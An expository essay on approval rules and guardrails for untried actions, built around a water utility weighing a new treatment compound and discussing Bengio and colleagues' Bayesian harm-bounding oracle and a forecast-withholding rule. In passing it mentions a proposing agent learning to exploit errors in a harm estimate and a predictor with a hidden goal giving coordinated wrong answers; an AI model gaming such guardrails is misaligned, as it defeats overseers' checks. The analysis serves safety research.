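An approval rule can do more than approve or reject a proposed action. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, list five responses: permit the action, add controls, request a revised plan, refer the action to a person, or switch to a safe fallback. It is harder to specify what should trigger each response when nobody has tried the action.

One rule refuses an action if the worst case within the bounds given by smoothness or other assumptions is unacceptable. Suppose the utility refuses anything that might be worse than leaving the water untreated. It would allow chlorine at 3.0 mg/L only if it assumes that the failure rate changes by at most 4 percentage points per mg/L. Without such an assumption, it would refuse every untried action.

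Unlike a penalty, this rule lets a planner search through a million actions without finding one whose true failure rate is above its stated worst case, provided the bounds are correct for every action. Statistical intervals don't offer this protection. Among 100 intervals with 95% coverage, about five will miss the true failure rate, and a planner looking for a low worst case will tend to pick those that lie below the true rate. A smoothness assumption that is false for only a few actions has the same weakness, because those few may have the lowest stated worst cases.

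### Using the most alarming plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule for cases where several theories could explain the data. The rule uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories, while taking into account how plausible each theory is. The paper compares this to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the most worried member's estimate of harm is always at least as high as the correct member's.

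In the simpler version, the data D are independent draws from a fixed process. For an action and its circumstances x, the approver finds the theory τ̃ that maximizes

P(τ | D) · P(harm | x, τ)

Once there are enough data, the harm probability under the true theory τ* is no higher than under this one:

P(harm | x, τ*) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃)

The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero, and that no two theories predict the same distribution of data. The second assumption fails for an untried action. Worlds A and B, in which the compound's chance of harm is 0.01 and 0.9, predict the same records. With prior odds of 99 to 1 for World A, multiplying each world's probability by its chance of harm gives 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for World A and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0090 for World B. The rule would choose World A and give a bound of 0.01 even if World B were true, and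 more of the same records would never correct the error.

The second version needs neither independent data nor distinguishable theories. The approver ranks the theories by their current probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds at all times and for every action:

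P(harm | x, τ*) ≤ the highest P(harm | x, τ) among the theories kept, provided that α < δ · P(τ*)

Here P(τ*) is the prior probability of the true theory. To be covered at δ = 5% if World B is true, the utility needs α below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. If it sets α at 0.0004, World B stays on the list at 1% probability, the bound is 0.9, and the rule rejects the compound. If the utility treated two batches and both passed, the probability of World B would fall to about 0.0001, so World B would drop off the list and the bound would fall to 0.01.

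Choosing α is difficult because it has to be small enough to keep the true theory on the list, and nobody knows that theory's prior probability. If the compound is dangerous because of a reaction with a prior probability of one in a million, α must be below 0.00000005. The list would then include many far-fetched theories. Some of them would predict disaster for almost any new compound, and existing records can't rule them out.

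Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated game with ten options. Each option has ten yes-or-no features, a hidden formula turns the features into an average reward, and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. With α close to 0, the rule rejected almost every option, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few options, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a simpler rule that averages the harm probability over all the theories. The game is easier than the utility's problem because trying one option gives evidence about every option that shares its features. The researchers list excessive caution as an open problem, along with how to stop the agent that proposes actions from learning to exploit errors in the harm estimate.

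*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) defends averaging, choosing actions by their expected result over all plausible models rather than their result under a near-worst one. Such a rule would approve the compound at odds of 99 to 1, which is a reasonable bet if the odds are well founded and the utility can withstand a loss. If the odds are only a guess, the rule provides no firmer basis for approval.

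### Rejecting improbable premises and withholding predictions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a guardrail that would reject questions whose premise is nearly impossible and refer ambiguous cases to people, to keep capable systems from exploiting undefined or unstable probabilities. If used to test for missing evidence, this rule can reject questions that have enough evidence and allow questions that don't.

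An approver needs to check the evidence about an action's effects, which is separate from the action's probability. The chance that any given batch gets chlorine at 2.0 mg/L during a total solar eclipse is tiny, so the rule might reject a question about that treatment. But an eclipse doesn't affect how chlorine works, and we know from 4,000 batches what that dose does. The new compound is easy to describe, and once a planner has recommended it, the rule accepts the question even though nobody has any evidence about the answer.

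The withholding rule in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* looks at consequences instead. The system estimates the probability of harm if it releases its forecast and if it withholds it, and outputs "noprediction" when

log odds(harm | release) − log odds(harm | withhold) ≥ α

This α limits added risk and is unrelated to the α that selects theories. Suppose harm means a failed sample, and the utility will use the compound if it receives the forecast and otherwise use chlorine, which has a 6% failure rate. A predictor that starts with even odds on Worlds A and B gives the compound a 0.455 chance of failure. Compared with chlorine, this raises the log odds of failure by about 2.6, a 13-fold increase in the odds. A predictor that starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of World A forecasts a 0.019 chance of failure, which is lower than chlorine's, so the system releases the forecast.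 If World B is true, the utility will then use a compound that spoils nine batches in ten.

The paper's safety guarantee addresses predictors that would cause harm through a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, as a system with a hidden goal might. It explicitly excludes harm from unintended errors due to missing data, so it does not cover this accident. The paper also acknowledges that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare questions, and compares this to established theories that fail when experiments reach untested conditions. Its argument assumes that large errors are rare among the questions people ask. A planner that searches for favorable forecasts makes this assumption less likely to hold, because it selects the questions on which the predictor is too optimistic.

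### Substituting an action that the records cover

Statisticians often respond to missing overlap by changing the question, as Bulbulia and colleagues did for religious attendance. They may also trim the population by dropping the cases where one of the treatments never occurs. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* points out that trimming changes the quantity being estimated and limits the conclusion to the people who remain.

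An approval rule can do the same with actions. If the utility has used ultraviolet light only on clear water, the rule can allow it for clear batches and keep the existing treatment for muddy ones. It can also replace a chlorine dose of 3.0 mg/L with the nearest recorded dose, 2.0 mg/L. Fujimoto and colleagues applied this principle when they restricted agents to familiar actions. Jia and colleagues' experiment applied it by averaging demonstrations, which beat the model's own choices by a wide margin.

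The forecast then applies to the substitute, not the planner's proposal, and the substitute may be inappropriate. The planner might have proposed the higher dose because a new contaminant survives the lower one. If so, the records for 2.0 mg/L come from water unlike today's. For the new compound, it isn't clear which recorded action is nearest.

Substitution also prevents the utility from finding anything better than what it already does. If it had always followed this rule, it would never have started using chlorine.

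### The cost of refusal and the value of a small trial

The best treatment in the utility's records is ultraviolet light, which fails 5% of the time. If the utility treats 10,000 batches a year, about 500 fail. In World A, the compound would reduce this to 100, so refusing it would mean 400 more failures a year. In World B, using the compound on every batch would cause 9,000 failures a year. The compound therefore has fewer expected failures than ultraviolet light only if the probability of World B is below about 4.5%.

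Refusing an action can also be more dangerous than taking it. Suppose a chemical spill upstream makes the existing treatments fail 60% of the time. A rule based only on the worst case would still refuse the compound because its failure rate could be 90%, even though its expected failure rate is 45.5% if the best and worst cases are equally likely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* assumes that withholding a forecast is the conservative option and notes that situations where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis. An approver should therefore forecast the results of both refusing an action and taking it.

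Research on offline reinforcement learning also suggests that banning all unfamiliar actions goes too far. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which limited, controlled extrapolation beyond the data improved results. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) tries to separate beneficial unfamiliar actions from harmful ones and penalize only the harmful ones. In one of its checks, the actions labeled beneficial have higher values, but those values are the learned model's own estimates, so the check can't show whether the actions are good or merely overrated.

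A small trial avoids much of this dilemma because it creates the missing support. The utility could treat ten batches with the compound in an isolated tank, test them and discard the water. In World B about nine of them would fail, and in World A probably none would. The utility can lose at most ten batches, and it would learn nearly everything it needs to tell which world it is in. If it then uses the compound more widely, it should choose the treated batches at random, so that the new records have overlap without confounding.

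The trial is itself an untried action, so someone still has to approve it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes selecting experiments likely to distinguish between competing theories and screening them for danger with the same guardrail. A trial is easier to approve than full use if the utility can contain it, reverse it and see the results before acting further, but these conditions limit what the utility can learn. Ten batches in a tank would not reveal that the compound corrodes pipes over five years, and a trial in clear winter water would provide no data on muddy spring water.

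The selection problem can also recur during testing. Suppose the planner submits 100 compounds, each with a true failure rate of 20%, and the utility tests ten batches of each. Each compound has an 11% chance of passing all ten tests, so about 11 of the 100 would look perfect. The utility can correct for this by retesting the apparent winners on new batches and judging them only by the new results.
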